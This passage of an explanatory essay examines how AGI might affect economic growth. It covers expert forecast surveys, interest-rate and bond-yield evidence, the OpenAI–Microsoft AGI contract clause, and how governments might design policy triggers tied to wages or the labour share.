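None of these studies can show whether anything changed after executives at OpenAI and Nvidia announced AGI in September 2026. Fairlie and Wu have data only up to August, and He and colleagues only up to April, which gives later researchers a baseline. Furman's estimates show no break, but they run only to the end of September, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is hardly enough time for one to appear.

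The announcement itself had little practical effect, as Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term "AGI" no longer triggered any contract provisions.

Even complete figures for the autumn would reveal a change in growth only if it were very large. Suppose annual US growth rose immediately from 2 to 3 percent. After three months, GDP would be about a quarter of one percent higher than otherwise, a difference that later revisions to the official figures could easily erase. If growth rose to 10 percent, GDP would be nearly 2 percent higher after three months, which economists would notice. A few months of ordinary growth could therefore rule out an immediate jump of that size, which hardly anyone on either side predicted.

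Both sides can also explain why the autumn brought little visible economic change. Kapoor and Narayanan expect effects to take decades. Someone who expects a break when AI can do all work can reply that Astra cannot. And if an enthusiastic software company with unlimited AI tools needed ten months to double its output, three months is too short to judge the effect on an economy that includes hospitals, shops and building sites.

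Comparing successive generations of tools would be more informative than watching GDP for a few months. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised releases of finished software by 10 percent, and that agents working alongside a programmer raised them by another 20 percent. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can also remove later bottlenecks that do not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. If future tools raised releases nearly as much as they raised commits, AI would be removing bottlenecks as well as writing code, and there would be much less reason to expect decades of delay.

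## How do the two views change forecasts, asset prices and policy?

Investors and governments cannot tell from a few months of GDP figures whether AI has changed an economy's path, so they have to act on forecasts. If they think of AGI as an event, they need to forecast its date. The dates experts give depend heavily on how the question describes the event.

### Dates that move with the wording

In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be better than people at every task, and when machines would have automated all occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by the research organisation RAND, gives the median answers as 2047 and 2116. These are hard to reconcile if respondents were thinking only about what machines can do, because a machine that does every task better than people could also do every occupation. RAND takes the second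 question to cover deployment as well, in which case the 69-year gap is a forecast of very slow adoption. The medians in the 2022 survey were 2060 and 2164, so the two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent forecasts, from a survey in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80 percent and had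 a median date of 2047.

Experts give an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050. Together, these imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Based on their other answers, the chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, though this is approximate because it combines medians from different questions. A footnote in the same article describes the target as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different standard.

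Forecasts of a rising quantity are easier to check. The panel also predicted METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, roughly the recent pace of METR's main measure, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in about ten months. The experts therefore either expected a marked slowdown or did not extend the trend.

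Some disagreements about dates disappear once forecasters say what they are predicting. RAND treats AGI as a family of concepts and separates three stages: a capability first exists, people put it into widely used products, and its effects on society become measurable. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. But people in the same organisation, with the same data and definition, still reach very different conclusions.

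### Growth if AI advances quickly

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030 and then forecast the economy under each.

In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, which Cunningham regards as close to AGI, it surpasses every freelance programmer. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their median forecast for annual US growth in 2050 was 2.5 percent overall and 3.5 percent under the rapid scenario. In that scenario, they also expected labour force participation,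 the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent. They attributed roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

The range around these forecasts matters more than the medians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists' 80 percent range for growth in the rapid scenario runs from 1 to 7 percent. An economist certain that AI would advance rapidly would raise the growth forecast by about one percentage point and still face a range six points wide. Similarly, Karger and colleagues formally break down the disagreement among experts and find that it comes mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

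This counts against Cunningham's view that economists and AI researchers disagree mostly about capability, but it does not test what would happen if AI could do all work.

### A smooth forecast of a sudden event

Investors have to price future growth today, whether it will rise gradually or jump. Suppose growth is 2 percent a year until AI can do all work and 10 percent afterwards. Nobody knows the date, but the event has a constant arrival rate of 5 percent a year. The chance that it happens within t years is then:

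1 − e^(−0.05t)

For ten years this is 39 percent. Expected growth in year ten is 61 percent of 2 plus 39 percent of 10, or about 5.1 percent, although the economy in this example only ever grows at 2 or 10 percent.

Expected growth reaches 7.1 percent in year twenty and 8.2 percent in year thirty. Plotted on a chart, it is a smooth curve, although every possible future contains one sudden break. A smooth forecast is therefore no evidence that the forecaster expects smooth change. (An arrival rate of 5 percent is also high. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply an average of about 2 percent a year up to 2050, for an AGI that would not have to do physical work.)

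Now imagine a second economy in which growth rises gradually along that same curve, and everyone knows it will. To compare the two, one needs the link between growth and interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. In its simplest form, known as the Ramsey rule, the link is:

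r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is people's impatience, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1. Growth of 1 percent then gives an interest rate of 2 percent, while growth of 30 percent, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, gives 31 percent.

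Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate again, because people save in case the good outcome doesn't come. The table shows the ten-year real interest rate in each economy, with ρ at 1 percent.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Growth rises gradually along the curve | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Growth jumps from 2% to 10% at an unknown date | 4.4% | 7.4% |

A trader who knew ρ and σ could infer from a rate of about 4.5 percent that investors expected faster growth, but not whether they expected a gradual rise or a jump.

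With σ at 1, the ten-year rate in the gradual economy climbs from 4.7 to 7.2 percent over a decade. In the other economy, it stays at 4.4 percent until the event, then jumps to 11 percent. The price of a bond that pays $100 in ten years would immediately fall from about $64 to $33, which could ruin a bank or pension fund that had planned around the smooth forecast. In practice, investors would probably see some signs of the event beforehand and revise their estimate of its arrival rate, so part of the fall would come early.

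### What bond prices show

Chow and colleagues tested whether growth and interest rates are related, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of growth and inflation expectations from 89 countries. Where forecasters expected faster growth, long-term real rates were higher, and higher rates were followed by faster growth.

In the essay that became this paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Fear of extinction would not explain the low rates, because people who doubt they will live to spend their savings also save less, which raises rates. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call the worst and best outcomes "doom" and "bliss", and show that in their model the two have identical effects on bond prices.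 A rise in rates could therefore mean that investors expect either one. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing on the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, such as government borrowing. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, looked instead at how US government bond yields moved around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. If investors took each release as a sign of faster growth, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

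The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their median date for AGI closer. They were smaller and not statistically significant around the other 13. For comparison, raising the arrival rate in the example above from 5 to 5.4 percent would raise the ten-year rate by about 0.1 percentage points, not lower it.

The statistical evidence is moderate. Andrews and Farboodi compared the changes around releases with those around randomly chosen dates, and corrected for testing many bonds at once. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, or 8 percent under a second method that makes different assumptions. With 30 days on either side, the figures are 13 and 15 percent, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards. Thirty permanent falls of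 0.1 points would have lowered yields by 3 points in total, so either some of the falls faded or other news pushed yields back up.

Even if the falls are real, their cause is unclear. In the simplest model, they imply that the average release lowered either investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI to make investors gloomier about growth. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI profits may go to rich households that save most of their income and buy safe bonds, or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

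Growth could also speed up while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose from it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper with a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The safe interest rate nevertheless falls to nearly zero, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. If this model is right, low interest rates are not evidence against AGI.

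A follow-up paper, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), applies the same test to open models, which anyone can download and run. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields rose around releases of open models and fell around releases of closed ones. One possible explanation is that investors expected open models to spread the gains more widely.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had to settle in a contract what would count as reaching AGI, a question investors can leave vague. After Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was reached. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' attempts to define that point.

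| Agreement | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter defined AGI, but the announcement gave no test |
| 2023 | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, according to press reports |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it |
| April 2026 | They no longer need to know |

The $100 billion was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. The test was also less precise than it looks, because it reportedly depended on whether the systems had "the ability" to generate such profits, which someone would have to forecast.

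With the panel in place, OpenAI could not have ended Microsoft's rights just by declaring AGI. But the outcome would still have been all or nothing. If seven experts had split four to three over whether a system outperformed people at "most" economically valuable work, one person's reading of "most" could have decided who held rights worth billions of dollars.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI trigger in their agreement with fixed dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause had been dropped, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it had. Five months later, OpenAI's president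 said he believed the company had reached AGI. Under the earlier terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights.

A contract can also adjust gradually as AI progresses, without a trigger. For example, OpenAI's payments could fall by one percentage point of revenue for every $10 billion of annual profit. The outcome of a dispute over $1 billion of profit would then change the payments by a tenth of a percentage point of revenue, rather than determine whether they end. The parties would still have to agree on how to count profit, which a company can reduce by spending more on research.

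### Triggers for policy

Governments that plan for AI must also decide what will trigger their plans. RAND reports that in wargames held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. RAND suggests matching the trigger to the problem. Safety measures should follow capability, because a system can be dangerous before anyone outside the laboratory that built it uses it. Policies for workers can follow changes in the labour market.

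One of RAND's proposed warning signs is AI automating more than half of AI research. The one-half threshold is a convention, since published estimates differ on how much of the research AI would have to automate before progress started to accelerate. AI companies would also have to agree on how to measure the automated share.

A government could tie support for workers to the labour share or wages, neither of which requires a definition of AGI. Payments that rise gradually as the labour share falls are less sensitive to data revisions than payments that start at a threshold. Suppose a government promises every adult $10,000 a year once the labour share falls below 50 percent. If statisticians first reported 49.8 percent and later revised it to 50.3, the programme would have started by mistake. If the payment were instead $500 for each percentage point below 60, the same revision would change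 it by $250.

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice between a trigger and a formula. If the labour share fell to 40 percent while wages kept rising, every adult would receive $10,000 under the formula based on the labour share and nothing under one based on wages. The labour share suits a government that wants to share the gains from AI, while wages suit one that wants only to prevent hardship.

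Average wages can also mislead. Suppose 90 workers earn $60,000 each and ten younger ones earn $30,000, for an average of $57,000. If the younger workers all lose their jobs, the average wage rises to $60,000. Total pay divided by all 100 people is a better warning sign, because it falls to $54,000. This matters because, in the US payroll data, firms have so far adjusted the number of young people they employ more than the wages they pay.

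Any measure of observed effects lags behind the effects themselves. In Korinek and Suh's faster simulation, wages collapse after about three years, so a government that needed a year to confirm the fall and two more to pass a law would act only after the decline was over. A policy already tied to wages by a formula would respond as soon as the figures came out, and would end automatically if wages recovered, as they do in another of their simulations. A law triggered by the arrival of AGI would need a separate rule for when to stop.

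The two views also imply different times to start preparing. Suppose a new system of income support takes four years to build. If AI's effects grow gradually, a government can watch total pay and start building when it begins to fall. If the effects come suddenly, with an event that has an arrival rate of 5 percent a year, there is an 18 percent chance that it happens before the system is ready, even if work starts today. Waiting for signs of the event doesn't help, because with a constant arrival rate it is no more or less likely to be close after ten quiet years than it is now. Building early therefore makes sense even if a sudden break seems fairly unlikely, provided that the system is cheap compared with the harm it would prevent.

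The best policy also depends on whether people will still have work to move to. Retraining helps when AI takes over some tasks and makes others more valuable, but it does little if machines can do every job for less than a person needs to live on. Most economists in the study by Karger and colleagues favored the policy suited to the first case, with some 72 percent supporting retraining, compared with 37 percent for a universal basic income and 14 percent for a job guarantee.

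Even they expected little from retraining. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the rapid scenario, they predicted labour force participation would fall by 3.5 percentage points by 2030 and retraining would restore about one point. They gave the programme a 10 percent chance of being adopted.
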